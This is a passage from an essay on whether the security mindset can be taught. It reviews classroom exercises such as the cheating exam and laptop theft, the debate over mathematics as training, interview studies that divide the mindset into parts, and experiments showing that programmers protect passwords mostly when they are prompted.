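- At the first plot point, something unexpected happens. The boy finds a way to make the monitor send yesterday's readings again.
- Act II follows the consequences. His parents and the school nurse see healthy numbers while he becomes ill.
- At the second plot point, the characters learn what went wrong, which is that nobody could tell an old reading from a new one.
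- Act III explores what follows from a redesign. Perhaps the new monitor raises an alarm whenever it loses its connection, and his parents learn to ignore it.

The adversary in this plot is the patient, and a student who pictured only criminals and hackers would have missed him. The exercise can also reveal problems with defences. Kohno and Johnson mentioned a proposal to tattoo passwords on patients who have wireless medical implants. The tattoo might look good in a threat model because patients can't leave it at home, but it could remind some of them of concentration camps.

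Students were supposed to keep practising outside class. A student who saw an advertisement for a games console might wonder whether it would make a good story, and Kohno and Johnson thought this was useful practice even if she rejected the idea. At the end, each group wrote two or three pages on how its understanding had changed. In the class announcement, *Science Fiction Prototyping, the Broader Content, and Computer Security*, Johnson and Kohno asked which issues had come up that the students hadn't seen before.

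Kohno and Johnson considered the experiment a success, based on student feedback and their own "subjective observations" of students' progress. Some students called the project fun and rewarding. Others were surprised to find so much creative writing in a computer science course, and they learned the details only after the deadline for dropping it. Neither the feedback nor the observations show whether the students noticed more flaws afterwards.

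### Cheating and stealing for credit

Other teachers have tried to train adversarial thinking by making students break a rule. *Embracing the Kobayashi Maru*, by Conti and Caroland, describes the exam Wolff mentioned, in which all 20 students cheated successfully. The title refers to an unwinnable training exercise in *Star Trek* that Captain Kirk beat by reprogramming the simulator.

Conti and Caroland told their students, at short notice, to write down the first 100 digits of pi from memory. When the class protested, the teachers explained that they expected everyone to cheat, together if they liked, and offered a prize for the most creative method. The winner made a false textbook cover with the digits in matching type and stuck it on with hair spray. Another student wrote out the answers beforehand and handed them in, since the teachers never supplied an exam sheet. Another learned ten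 digits and made up the other ninety, guessing correctly that nobody would check them.

The exercise is good practice at finding the unchecked assumptions in a system. In the discussion afterwards, one student said he could have put answer sheets in the printer tray and then asked for paper. The teachers often took spare paper from that tray, so they would have handed him the answers themselves. The exercise was part of a larger set of lessons in which students also picked padlocks and listed unusual uses for a fork.

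But breaking an exam is easier than designing a secure one. A reader of Schneier's *Teaching the Security Mindset* (2012), a blog post about the exam, objected that the mindset is about building secure things, not just defeating other people's. The success rate doesn't prove much either, because Conti and Caroland admitted they had not tried very hard to catch anyone.

They had considered a more revealing version, in which students would have to cheat on their own initiative. They decided against it because it would put students in an unfair ethical position, and because they expected most or all students to fail the exam rather than cheat. The second reason is also a problem for using such an exam to test whether students notice ways to cheat without being prompted, since an honest student who sees how to cheat and decides not to will get the same result as one who sees nothing.

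*Training students to steal* (Dimkov, Pieters and Hartel, 2011) describes a practical assignment in computer security at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, in which students stole laptops. According to *Stealing for science* (2012), a news report on Trajce Dimkov's doctoral research, he lent laptops to 30 randomly chosen staff, telling them that they were taking part in a user survey, and then asked students to steal the machines for course credit. The staff had instructions to chain the laptops to their desks, protect them with passwords and lock the door when they left. Shaw reported in *How secure is your security?* that 30 of the 60 attempts succeeded anyway, and that people's behaviour mattered more than the locks. A student learns from this that a chain is useless if she can persuade somebody to undo it. But the success rate measures how careful the staff were, and there is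 no similar figure for what the students learned.

A related course at Twente had students "think thief", or take the point of view of a motivated offender. Hartel and Junger (2012), in *Teaching Information Security students to "Think thief"*, thought that other courses concentrated too much on technical attacks. They divided 37 master's students into 13 teams, each of which designed a study of a crime or security problem. One student had lost his wallet and used a temporary identity document from the police to get a new card and some money from his bank. His team then chose 100 people from the university's telephone directory and found it easy to collect most of the information needed to do the same in their names.

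Like the student at the dealership, he had spotted a flaw in an ordinary errand while taking a course that rewarded such discoveries. Kohno hoped immersion would have roughly this effect, but we don't know whether either student would have noticed the flaw a year earlier, or would still notice one a year later. Hartel and Junger wrote that they were "confident" their students had learned a valuable skill. They taught the students to plan experiments with control groups, but did not measure the effect of the course.

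### Mathematics as training

Colin Percival (2008), in *Security is Mathematics*, replied to Schneier's essay by arguing that universities had been teaching the security mindset for centuries in their mathematics departments. A proof is wrong if it leaves out a single case or relies on an unjustified assumption, even if its conclusion is true. Students who write proofs for four years therefore get constant practice at questioning assumptions.

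Percival's example from his own work was a randomised algorithm in his doctoral thesis. To prove a limit on its errors, he needed to know that there are at least x/(log x)² primes between x and x(1 + 2/log x), about half the number one would expect. He thought most computer scientists would have assumed that primes behave as if random, but he spent a page proving the bound. When he writes security-critical code, he also works out in his head how he would prove it correct, which forces him to consider exceptionally large inputs, corrupted files and connections that close at the wrong moment. He argued that most security flaws come from rare cases like these, because people soon find bugs that occur all the time.

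This is a good argument when applied to software. A proof that a program behaves correctly for every input also covers the inputs that an opponent would choose, so the programmer doesn't have to imagine the opponent. Writing proofs is closer to the deep security mindset than taking an exam in cheating, because it trains people to write down what safety depends on.

Real systems, however, are not closed. In a mathematics exam, the question states the definitions and assumptions, and everything a student could overlook follows from them. Even if we proved that the dealership's computer always finds the right record for the surname the attendant types, the thief from the shuttle would still get the car, because the theorem doesn't cover who is standing at the counter. Testing the software would not find this flaw either, although Percival thought that the bugs proofs miss tend to be slips, such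 as a missing semicolon, which a little testing will find.

Khovanova, a mathematician, missed the shortcut in her telephone-directory cipher until a pupil showed it to her, which counts against Percival's further claim that all mathematicians have the mindset.

Percival's evidence that mathematics departments create the habit is also weak. He described his first course in analysis, at Simon Fraser University in 1995, where the average mark on the first mid-term was 29 percent and only three of about 40 students, including him, scored more than half. He noted that people often call it the course that decides who will get a mathematics degree. If students who struggle with proofs leave, this selection effect would make those who graduate good at questioning assumptions even if the department had taught them very little.

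### What the teachers did not measure

The same problem affects the security courses. CSE 484 was an optional course for students near the end of their degrees, Conti and Caroland taught students of cyber warfare, and the Twente students were taking a master's in information security.

The teachers mostly judged their exercises by whether students enjoyed them and seemed to think differently. People practise more when they enjoy it, but students can enjoy a course without changing their habits. *Teaching the Security Mindset With Reference Monitors* describes an assignment in which students write and attack a function that controls access to data. Its evaluation included a survey of what students knew about the concepts, which is better than feedback alone but doesn't measure the mindset.

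Conti and Caroland claimed that students remember cheating exercises for a long time, but reported no follow-up. Alan Kaminsky, who described himself as a computer science professor, complained about this in a comment on Schneier's post. He wanted someone to ask 20 students who had done the exercise and 20 who had not to build a secure system a year later, then compare the results. Another reader replied that a few hours of teaching rarely have a visible effect after a year, so almost any part of a curriculum would fail such a test. That objection seems fair for a single exam, but it doesn't justify failing to test a whole course.

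Teachers in Kohno's department at the University of Washington sometimes assign the security review twice, early in the term and again later with a different technology, according to the department's *Computer Security & Privacy Educational Resources and Modules*. An easy first step would be to remove the names and dates and have graders compare the two sets, but it isn't clear that anyone has done this. The same page recommends academic papers about several of the department's other assignments, but offers only an article in the popular press on the value of the security review.

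In this comparison, students might do better the second time because they knew the format or had chosen an easier product. The teachers would therefore need to assign two products, with half the class starting on one and half on the other. They would also need a comparison group that had not been taught. Even then, the scores would measure only what students notice when prompted.

The blog could provide some evidence about the early years, because its posts are dated and each student had to contribute every week. The dealership review went up on 14 March 2008, near the end of the term. Comparing it with the same student's posts from January would be a small test of whether she had improved or had been good at this all along.

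## The case that it is several abilities and not one

If the dealership review were better than the same student's posts from January, we would know she had improved, but not at what. She did at least three things in it: she noticed that a surname was enough to collect a car, worked out how a thief could exploit this, and judged that the risk was acceptable. Somebody could be good at one of these and bad at the others, and a course could improve one without improving the rest. In that case, "can it be taught?" has no single answer, and the two sides may be right about different abilities.

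The main evidence for dividing the mindset this way comes from interviews. Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues (2023), in *The security mindset: characteristics, development, and consequences*, spoke to 21 cybersecurity professionals who strongly identified with a minimal description of the mindset, which the researchers had drawn from earlier literature. They then used thematic analysis, a method in which researchers label passages of the transcripts and group the labels into themes. They ended up with three connected aspects:

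- **Monitoring** is watching for things that might be security anomalies.
- **Investigating** is looking into an anomaly more deeply to find out whether there is a flaw behind it.
- **Evaluating** is deciding how much the flaw matters in a larger context.

Schoenmakers and colleagues concluded that the three develop in different ways and have different consequences for a person's life and work. Some of the cases already described fit this quite well. The Bonn students who could explain hashing but didn't use it knew enough to investigate, and nothing had prompted them to start. Schneier spotted the attack on SmartWater immediately, but Felten worked out how much it reduced the product's value.

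But the interviews can't establish that the parts are separate abilities. Participants had to recognize themselves in the description, which might have excluded people who have the habit but never thought of it as special, and included people who merely like the image. They also described their own development from memory. The lack of a comparison group matters a good deal, because a doctor examining a rash also notices something odd, looks into it and decides whether it matters. Interviews with 21 doctors or tax inspectors might have produced much the same three themes. If so, the themes would be stages of diagnostic work in general, and whatever is peculiar to security would be something else, perhaps the assumption that somebody wants the system to fail.

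### What the habit costs

The participants mostly spoke well of the mindset, but they also said it put pressure on their mental health, caused tension at work and harmed personal relationships. Schoenmakers and colleagues had not found these disadvantages in earlier writing about the mindset. They may arise because a person who can't stop looking for flaws also finds them in a colleague's project or a partner's explanations.

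Surveys confirm that security work is stressful, but they don't measure how much of the stress comes from the mindset. *Associations Between IT Job Stressors and Anxiety, Depression, and Stress* cites a 2022–2023 report by the Chartered Institute of Information Security, a British professional body, in which 32 percent said that worry about a possible attack on their organisation kept them awake, up from 22 percent the year before. Of the 302 British respondents, 22 percent worked more than 48 hours a week. *Reintegration of cyber veterans* (2024) cites the institute's 2021 report, in which over half of cybersecurity professionals had trouble sleeping because of stress. Long hours and responsibility for other people's data would keep many people awake with or without the mindset. To separate the effects of the job from those of the mindset, researchers would have to compare people in the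 same jobs who differ in how much they monitor, and preferably measure them before they took the jobs.

The harms still matter to a teacher because some parts of the security mindset may cause more of them than others. An obvious hypothesis to test is that monitoring does most of the damage and evaluating limits it. A person who notices twenty flaws a day has twenty things to worry about if they have learned only to notice, but one if they can dismiss the other nineteen. A course that keeps Kohno's promise about advertisements should probably also teach students when to stop wondering.

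### One name for several things

*Against Mindset* (Padmos, 2018) makes a more radical objection. Padmos described the security mindset as a single attitude that enables people to think like an attacker, and argued that the field had adopted the idea with little evidence that such an attitude exists. He also argued that when people try to turn the mindset into something they can teach, they end up with a recipe or a skill. The classroom exercises partly support this, since a security review is a recipe with nine steps and smuggling the digits of pi into an exam is a skill.

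People use the term for different things. William Dutton's *Fostering a cyber security mindset* (2017) is about ordinary internet users, and Dutton wanted security to become part of their everyday choices. In an article for HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet, he defined the mindset as a set of attitudes, beliefs and values that motivate people to keep acting in ways that protect themselves and others online. A woman who installs every update and never reuses a password has the security mindset by that definition, even if she has never imagined an attack, but she may not have it by Schneier's. A campaign could therefore teach the mindset Dutton describes and have no effect on the one Schneier describes.

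Practitioners who believe the security mindset is a single trait sometimes describe more than one. *The Security Mindset, the Key to Success in the Security Field*, an article on the blog of the security company Tripwire, claims that all the excellent professionals its author has worked with had one important thing in common, which it describes as a peculiar mix of curiosity and paranoia. A person can have either quality without the other. Someone who trusts everybody may still take a lock apart to see how it works, and someone who fears a break-in may buy a second lock without being curious about how the first one works.

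Padmos wanted to replace the single mindset with several attitudes, each belonging to a role in the development of a system, from the first plans to everyday operation. The five roles are analyst, engineer, forecaster, architect and manager. If we take these titles in their ordinary sense, the British bank's cash machines can illustrate why one attitude might not suit all five. An analyst would try altering the account number on a card. An engineer would write the code that ties the PIN to the account, which takes patience and exactness. A forecaster would ask how many thieves will own a card encoder in five years. An architect would question whether the machines should check PINs by themselves, and a manager would decide whether overnight withdrawals are worth the risk. The analyst's delight in breaking things might make her a poor engineer, and the manager has to accept some flaws that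 the analyst would hate to leave.

Padmos showed how the scheme could help to shape a curriculum, but he didn't test whether it is true. Nobody has shown that people with the attitude he assigns to a role do better in that role than people with another attitude, so his complaint that the single mindset lacks evidence also applies to his own five. *Human Factors in the Cybersecurity of Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of research, offers a little indirect support by reporting that the best-performing cybersecurity teams have members who specialise in particular roles. But that could be because each member has practised one job, or because those teams are also well run in other ways, and neither explanation requires different roles to need different attitudes.

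Other writers divide the mindset differently. *Security Mindset Fundamentals and Second Language Learning* combines situational awareness, which means knowing what is going on around you, with analytical, creative and practical elements of adversarial thinking. It mainly argues that ordinary foreign-language lessons could introduce schoolchildren to security thinking. For *Cyberspace Vigilante or Security Sleuth*, Hill interviewed 20 threat hunters, who search an organisation's network for intruders, and identified 17 dimensions of the mindset. In the first MIRI dialogue, Yudkowsky divides it into only two parts, and Coral describes the second as defending against "mistakes in your own assumptions rather than against external adversaries".

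The number of parts ranges from two to 17, partly because the writers were dividing different things. Schoenmakers and colleagues divided a process into stages, Padmos divided a profession into jobs, and Hill was describing a kind of worker. Still, with such a wide range, no particular division can be treated as a finding. Dividing an activity on paper, as one could divide cooking into shopping, chopping and tasting, doesn't show that people have a separate talent for each part.

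### Which parts are knowledge, habit or temperament

Dividing the security mindset into several abilities is useful to a teacher if those abilities need different teaching. In *Thinking about Cybersecurity*, Dark (2015) asked what a security mindset is beyond a healthy dose of paranoia, and drew on neuroscience and the science of learning to consider whether educators can teach it and what that might entail. People learn facts, procedures and automatic responses in different ways. A student can pick up a fact from a lecture, but she needs practice and correction to learn a procedure. To acquire an automatic response, she has to meet the same cue many times, in the places where she will later need to respond to it. A course could therefore teach her facts about attacks very well without making her more likely to notice an attack.

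Monitoring looks most like a habit. A teacher can't tell students to notice something unprompted, because the instruction is itself a prompt, but she can arrange for them to meet the cue often. That was the purpose of Kohno's weekly blog. Monitoring also depends on knowledge, because spotting an anomaly requires knowing what to expect. Few of the British bank's customers could have noticed the flaw in its cards, since they didn't know what the magnetic strip held. The habit can also be narrow, as it was for the test engineer who wrote to Schneier.

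Temperament may matter as well. Anxious people and people who enjoy mischief probably look for flaws more often than contented people do. But they also get more practice that way, so a link between temperament and skill at noticing flaws wouldn't show that the skill is inborn.

**Investigating looks like a procedure that people can learn.** *Fuzzy to Clear* (2024), a study of how threat hunters think, describes a hunting session in three phases. Suppose that a clerk's account logs in at three in the morning. In the first phase, the hunter examines the alert and puts it in context, perhaps by checking whether the clerk often works at night. In the second, she searches for related activity, such as other logins from the same address, annotates what she finds, and records her mental model of what happened, perhaps as a timeline. In the third, she writes a report and engages other people, one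 of whom may know that the clerk is in Singapore, which could explain the hour of the login.

A teacher could put each of these steps on a worksheet and mark the result. However, the study illustrates them with an experienced hunter, Olivia, who leads a team of consultants, and a beginner who followed them might search in the wrong places. The steps also begin only once there is something to examine. *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), a study of people who attack systems for a living with the owners' permission, makes a related criticism of earlier research. One analysis of bug reports lists the data that professionals used but doesn't explain why they looked at a particular log file.

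*Understanding Hackers' Work* also cites an earlier study of hackers' characteristics, which included curiosity, strong self-motivation, tolerance of ambiguity, and the use of mental models and patterns. These are different kinds of characteristics. Mental models and patterns come from experience, much of which a teacher can supply by showing students many cases. Tolerance of ambiguity sounds more like temperament, and it would help a person keep going through the long stretch when she doesn't know whether there is a flaw to find. But the study can't establish whether hackers had this tolerance before they started or developed it after finding that patience brought results.

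**Evaluating seems to depend mostly on knowledge.** The student's verdict on the dealership relied on figures for car theft and recovery, and more suspicion can't make up for a lack of such facts. A bank's fraud department may know that an attack is possible but costs less than the defence, which an outsider who finds the attack can't see. Such knowledge can be learned, though slowly, because much of it is specific to one industry. Willingness to let a flaw go may also depend partly on temperament, and people who are proud of finding flaws could well be bad at letting them go.

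**Deep design doesn't fit into monitoring, investigating or evaluating.** A person could do all three perfectly and still only patch holes one at a time, which in Yudkowsky's terms is ordinary paranoia done well. Replacing stored passwords with hashes takes both knowledge of one-way functions and a willingness to question what the problem requires. Dark, Yang and colleagues (2016) wrote in *The Big Idea!* that the American shortage of security professionals was most acute among people able to design and build secure systems. They listed abstraction, problem solving and reasoning separately from adversarial thinking, so a course that taught only adversarial thinking, however well, would have left out most of their list.

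Dark and colleagues planned to develop these skills with model-eliciting activities, in which students build and revise a model of a realistic problem, and with representational fluency, the ability to move between different descriptions of the same thing. The cash machines again show why this could help. In a drawing of the system, the card, the machine and the key all appear connected. If a student redraws it as a table listing each item of data beside whatever proves it belongs with the others, the row for the account number has an empty cell, which she can see without imagining a thief. It is harder to know whether exercises like this teach her to choose a revealing description for a system that nobody has drawn before, which is what matters for deep design.

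### Whether the parts go together

Someone who believes in a single mindset can accept these divisions and still argue that the parts tend to occur in the same people, just as people with good vocabularies are usually better than average at mental arithmetic. Schoenmakers and colleagues themselves described their three aspects as interconnected.

How rare the complete security mindset is depends on how often its parts occur in the same people. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in ten is good at monitoring, one in ten at investigating and one in ten at evaluating. If these are always the same people, one in ten has all three abilities. If the abilities are unrelated, only one in a thousand does. An employer who met a thousand applicants would then see about one who had all three, and might well conclude that he was born with a special gift, although each ability was fairly common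 and perhaps teachable. If a course made half of its students good at each ability, and the abilities remained unrelated, one in eight would have all three. If it did this for monitoring alone, only one in 200 would, and the employer would hardly notice the improvement. So Yudkowsky's impression that the complete mindset is very rare doesn't count against teachers who say they can improve the parts.

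To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers would have to measure the parts separately in the same people. An ordinary security review can't do this, because a student who notices nothing has nothing to investigate or evaluate. Her low marks on all three would make the parts look connected even if they weren't. A better study would measure monitoring with several disguised tasks like the one in Bonn, then give everyone the same anomaly to investigate and the same list of flaws to rank by importance, so that failing one stage couldn't lower a person's score on the next.

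The participants should come from the general population or a broad group of students, because hiring can distort how the abilities appear to be related among professionals. If employers take anyone whose total ability is high enough, a professional who is weak at noticing must be strong at something else. The abilities could then look unrelated, or even negatively correlated, among professionals when they go together in everyone else. This is another reason why interviews with 21 professionals can't settle whether the security mindset is one ability or several.

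The raw correlations would also need two corrections. The first is for unreliable tests, which make abilities look less related than they are. The standard method divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If monitoring and investigating correlate at 0.35, and the tests have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.7, the corrected correlation is 0.35/√(0.5 × 0.7), or about 0.59. That would seem to support the view that the security mindset is a single ability.

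The second correction is for general reasoning ability, which helps with almost any test. If monitoring and investigating each had a corrected correlation of 0.7 with general reasoning, the correlation left between them would be (0.59 − 0.7 × 0.7)/(1 − 0.7²), or about 0.2. General reasoning would then account for most of what had looked like a security mindset. That would count against Coral's view that the mindset is separate from general intelligence, while a large correlation that remained after both corrections would support it.

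Finding all three parts of the security mindset together in experts wouldn't show that they were one ability, because one part can help develop another. Someone who notices more anomalies gets more practice at investigating them, and after ten years she will be good at both. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign some people to a course that taught only monitoring, then test all three parts immediately and again a year later. If investigating improved only at the later test, and only in those who had kept up the monitoring habit, practice would be the likely reason. If monitoring improved but the other parts didn't at either test, the parts would be separate for teaching purposes, however often they occur together in experts.

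## What people notice before any security training

To tell whether a course has changed anybody, researchers need to know how much of the security mindset people had before taking it. If the mindset is a rare disposition, as some think, most people should have little of it. The best evidence comes from studies of computing students and professional programmers, who are not typical of the public. Even in these groups, how much of the mindset people showed depended heavily on whether somebody had told them to expect security problems.

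### Students who knew that players would cheat

Jensen, Berland and Chatterjee (2025) ran the most direct test in *Do CS Undergraduates Show Evidence of a Security Mindset without Formal Coursework?* They asked 15 computer science undergraduates at a university in the American Midwest to think aloud while programming, each in a one-hour individual Zoom session. The students could look things up online but couldn't use AI assistants, which might have given them a list of attacks. Two had taken a course in cryptography, and the other 13 had no formal training in security.

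Jensen and colleagues adapted the task from the first stage of a build-break-fix contest, in which teams write software, attack each other's programs and repair their own. The students worked on a text adventure game with nine levels. Each level has one item that the player needs to finish it, and two optional health upgrades. When a player pauses, the game gives her a passcode, which she types in later to resume. The students had to write the code that creates and reads these passcodes. The researchers warned them that players would try to cheat and told them that the game should accept only passcodes it had generated, but didn't tell them how anyone might cheat.

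One student, whom Jensen and colleagues call P4, played the game for a while, reread the warning and decided to see whether he could cheat. He looked through the list of levels and typed "Ruin of the Ancients" as his passcode. The game took him straight to that level, the eighth, which he had never reached. In the starter code, the passcode was the name of the level. "Very easy to cheat," he said. In his own version, he replaced the names of the items with short strings of symbols.

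The researchers then labelled every sign of security thinking in the recordings and the code. Thirteen of the 15 students showed threat perception, for example by describing an attack or admitting that a design was weak. The same 13 showed secure design, which means making or discussing a choice intended to improve security. Eight students tried an attack. Excluding the two students who had studied cryptography, 11 of the remaining 13 showed both threat perception and secure design.

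Some of the students made sharp observations. P7 noticed almost as soon as he had read the instructions that a player on the third level should have at most four health upgrades, so a passcode with six was suspicious. P6 disguised his passcodes with a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and then guessed that it was "completely useless by most cryptographic standards". He had no training in security, but he could see his cipher from an attacker's side, unlike the inventor of Fast XOR, the weak cipher in Yudkowsky's dialogue.

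The remaining two students, P10 and P11, designed their passcodes as if nobody would cheat. P11 saved the player's progress in a plain text file that anyone could open. At one point he planned to keep every saved game in a list, and dismissed the possibility that somebody might fill it up, saying he knew that "there are no crazy people" who would start a million games. Although he had just read a warning, he sounds a lot like Mr. Topaz, who had received none and was sure that nobody would program his drones to give money to just anyone.

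So the prediction was wrong for these students, at least for adversarial thinking after a hint. With only 15 volunteers, the true share among similar students could be anywhere from about 60 to 95 percent, which is a majority even at the low end.

The standard was also low, since a student could count towards the 13 with a single remark, and Jensen and colleagues deliberately did not score the quality of the defences. Many of the defences were easy to break. Three students used shift ciphers like P6's, and a player who knows what one such passcode means can work out the shift and write her own. P12 recorded a player's items as a row of ones and zeros, so that 101000000 meant she had the first and third. She could learn which digit to change just by comparing her passcodes before and after picking up an item.

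Most of the students tried to hide what the passcode meant, although the instructions asked them to reject any passcode that the game had not generated. Hiding the meaning works only until somebody figures out how it is hidden. P4 came closer by suggesting that the game record the passcodes it issued and check new entries against that record. P13 similarly suggested checking passcodes against a log of what the player had done. A forger who understood the format perfectly would still fail unless she could also change the record. This is a small step towards the deep security mindset, because the game's safety would no longer depend on keeping the format secret.

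The number of students who tried an attack may also overstate how many were thinking about security. Seven of the eight did so while getting to know the game, by exploiting a feature that let players restore their health by any amount they typed. Someone who enters 500 may be imagining a cheat, or may just be curious about the program. After reading the instructions, only six of the 15 students described the task as securing the game or preventing cheating. On average, those six showed more signs of security thinking than the others. Describing a problem as a security problem may help people think about security, or people who already think that way may be more likely to use the description.

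### Finding abuses in systems they could not build

A larger study of beginners produced similar results. In *Early Post-Secondary Student Performance of Adversarial Thinking*, Young and Krishnamurthi (2021) analysed homework from an introductory computing course at Brown University in autumn 2020. The class began with 122 students, most of whom were first-years with little or no security education. Seven of the assignments combined a programming task with a reading and a question about technology and society. The researchers sampled 20 to 25 answers to each question, covering 105 students in all.

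In the first week, students had to paste text into a plagiarism detector, then alter the text to fool the software without changing the meaning. Some replaced letters with symbols that look the same to a person but not to a computer, much as scammers register web addresses that resemble a bank's. Others used the rules of logic to turn sentences into equivalent ones. In a later question, students had to suggest hidden ways to abuse the class's discussion forum. One student pointed out that the forum marked staff with a yellow star, so anybody could fool most people by adding a star emoji to their surname.

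Young and Krishnamurthi counted an answer as perspective-taking if the respondent considered other people's goals or experiences, discussed assumptions built into software or its users, or identified a concrete unintended use of a feature. On the forum question, 23 of 24 answers met this standard. Across all seven questions, 114 of 163 did, or 70 percent.

The researchers deliberately defined adversarial thinking this broadly to include harms such as bias. A student could earn credit for noticing, as one did, that apps often put their buttons where a right-handed person's thumb can reach them. Noticing this takes some imagination, but left-handed users don't face an opponent here, so in Cahalan's terms it is an unintelligent failure. The 70 percent figure therefore overstates how many students were thinking about attackers.

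The students had a little training by the end of the term, because they received written comments on most of their answers, so the two questions set in the first week are the best guide to what they could do on arrival. On the question about how aggregating people's opinions can go wrong, 22 of 25 answers earned the credit for perspective-taking. Only five did on the plagiarism question, but 13 went beyond reporting what happened when the students tried to trick the detector. The course's professor and the teaching assistant in charge of the readings marked the sampled answers, and they might have been inclined to see good work. Brown is also very selective, so a less privileged class might do worse.

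The students needed little technical knowledge to find ways in which a search engine or a social network would go wrong, and they couldn't have built either one. Schneier thought domain expertise was easier to teach than the security mindset, and these students had begun to develop the mindset without it. But their lack of expertise limited what they found. Most of their points were about people and society, and relatively few were about how the software worked.

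### When nobody mentions security

Both studies told students what to look for, at least roughly. The Brown homework also contains a hint of what happens otherwise, because Young and Krishnamurthi recorded whether students experimented with a system and reflected on the results. Three of the questions invited students to try something out, and 35 of the 74 sampled answers to them showed this kind of experimenting. Three others did not ask for it, and the figure was five out of 65. (The forum question is a special case, because it told students that they need not test their ideas and must not try them on anyone without permission.)

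One of those three questions was about how popular websites force people to live in "someone else's imagination". Students could have opened an account posing as a different kind of person and looked around, but none of the 20 sampled groups did. The comparison is only suggestive, because the questions differed in other ways and some gave students less to test.

The password experiments provide a fairer comparison, because everyone did the same programming job and the researchers asked only some of them for security. In the first experiment, Naiakshina and colleagues found that none of the ten students in Bonn who weren't asked for security protected the passwords. *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018) expanded the experiment to 40 students, but 18 of them came from the original group, so it was not an independent replication. The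 researchers randomly assigned students to conditions while balancing the groups for skill.

The researchers asked 20 students to store passwords securely. Of these, 14 tried and 12 at least hashed the passwords. Of the 20 students who weren't asked, two tried, and neither submitted a secure solution. One of the two had the passwords hashed at one stage, but he accidentally deleted part of his code and couldn't repair it. Because the students were randomly assigned to the two groups, a gap of 14 to two in attempts is very unlikely to be due to chance.

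The unprompted students gave various explanations afterwards:

- Eight had not been aware that hashing and salting were important for storing passwords.
- Three said that getting the program to work mattered more to them than security.
- Three knew that the task needed security but gave no reason for leaving it out.
- Two said that security was not part of the task.
- Two believed that the passwords were secure, although they had done nothing to protect them.
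- Two had tried and failed.

If we take these answers at face value, about half of the group did not know about the problem. Most of the others knew enough to do better, but either did not think it was their job or put it off. However, some may have claimed to know about the problem out of embarrassment, and others may have claimed ignorance to avoid explaining themselves.

People are also poor judges of what they would do without being asked. Fourteen of the prompted students believed they had stored the passwords securely, and nine of those fourteen said they would have done so without the request. The results from the unprompted group suggest that most of the nine were wrong.

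To address the possible objection that students in a laboratory have no real users to protect, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues hired freelance programmers through a made-up company for what looked like an ordinary job (*If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, 2019). *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* (Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith, 2022) reports that the freelancers behaved much as the students had.

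*Replication* (Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment with freelancers who knew they were in a study. Fifteen of the 22 prompted freelancers submitted secure code, compared with five of the 21 unprompted. Danilova and colleagues concluded that hiding the study from the earlier freelancers had not made a large difference. The artificial setting is therefore unlikely to explain much of the result. Company developers stored passwords more securely than students or freelancers, but Naiakshina and colleagues report that prompting still affected what these developers did.

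In all these experiments, the programmers were busy making something work, which might have distracted them from security. So the same team asked 44 freelancers to review working code that stored passwords insecurely, without having to program anything themselves. Naiakshina and colleagues write that prompting had similar effects. Since a reviewer's job is to find faults, the pressure of building something can't be the only reason people miss insecure password storage.

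Yet most programmers do protect passwords unasked in some conditions. Naiakshina and colleagues describe an online experiment by Acar and others with 307 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Nobody asked these participants to consider security, but only 17.4 percent stored the passwords as plain text. They were more experienced than the Bonn students, which probably helped. They also had a much shorter task, completing a single function to store users' credentials, while in Bonn the password was one detail in up to a day's work. A programmer might well notice the problem in the short task and overlook it in the long one. If so, the result of a disguised test depends on the situation as well as the person, and one failure is weak evidence that somebody lacks the disposition.

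### Why both sides can cite these results

Many people with little or no security training can find flaws when told that an attacker exists, but far fewer look for them when nobody tells them. These studies support both claims, though with evidence from different tasks. Jensen and colleagues warned every student about cheats, so we don't know how many of the 13 would have thought of cheating without the warning. The prompted programmers in the password experiments didn't have to find a flaw, since the request told them what to protect. All 12 of the Bonn students who succeeded had copied code from websites. This was sensible and often led to better security than they could have designed themselves, but a student can do it without thinking about an attacker. The code-review experiment comes closest to testing both claims at once, because prompted and unprompted people looked for faults in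 the same kind of code.

Teachers can point out that a few words in the instructions made a large difference. Coral suspected that some people may lack the wiring for adversarial thinking, but that would make the Brown students and the game's 13 defenders hard to explain. If the ability is already there, a course has to turn it into a habit, which should be easier than creating it from nothing. Jensen and colleagues drew roughly this conclusion, and recommended frequent small assignments in ordinary programming courses, each asking students to consider an open-ended threat. The weak point in the argument is that a reminder works only while it is in front of someone. A student who protects passwords because her employer asks may not protect the next set if the next employer says nothing.

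Someone who thinks the mindset is rare can reply that only the unprompted groups matter, because Schneier was describing people who look for flaws without being asked. In those groups, none of the 20 students and five of the 21 freelancers avoided a flaw whose remedy is in the textbooks. Even more of them would presumably have missed a new kind of flaw. The studies also don't test Yudkowsky's claim about the deep security mindset, since nobody in them had to design a new kind of secure system and defend it against experts. The weak ciphers in the game give little reason for optimism about beginners, either.

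But a habit can be rare before training and still be easy to teach. Hardly anyone can read music before their first lesson. The few who looked without being asked may also have learned to do so somewhere. One of the Bonn students told Naiakshina and colleagues that he would have protected the passwords even without the request, because a colleague had suffered the consequences of storing them insecurely. If he was right about himself, he had learned the habit from his colleague's experience. But he was in the group that was asked to protect them, so the experiment couldn't test his claim.

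## What courses, games and contests change

If the habit of looking for flaws is rare before training but easy to teach, people should behave differently after a course. Several teachers have tried to check this, usually by comparing a class before and after the lessons, or with an earlier year's class. Some only asked whether people liked the training.

### Capture the flag

Capture the flag is a contest in which players attack a system that the organisers have deliberately made vulnerable. The flag is a short piece of text stored where only a successful attacker can read it, such as in a file on the administrator's account. Scoring is easy because anyone who submits the right text has evidently got in.

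These contests give players a lot of practice at investigating, but much less at monitoring. A player who has found nothing after two hours keeps going because she knows there is a flaw, but nobody tells her whether the software she uses at work has one.

*Enhancing Cybersecurity Skills by Creating Serious Games* (Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues, 2018) describes a variation in which students wrote the games. Undergraduates at Masaryk University in Brno played an example game, learned about common attacks, and then worked mostly in pairs. Each team chose a topic, such as using a weakness to gain access to a system, then invented a story, divided the attack into levels and set up the virtual machines. In a follow-up course, students wrote tutorials on defending a network service. Some of these could end with automated attacks on the player's finished defences.

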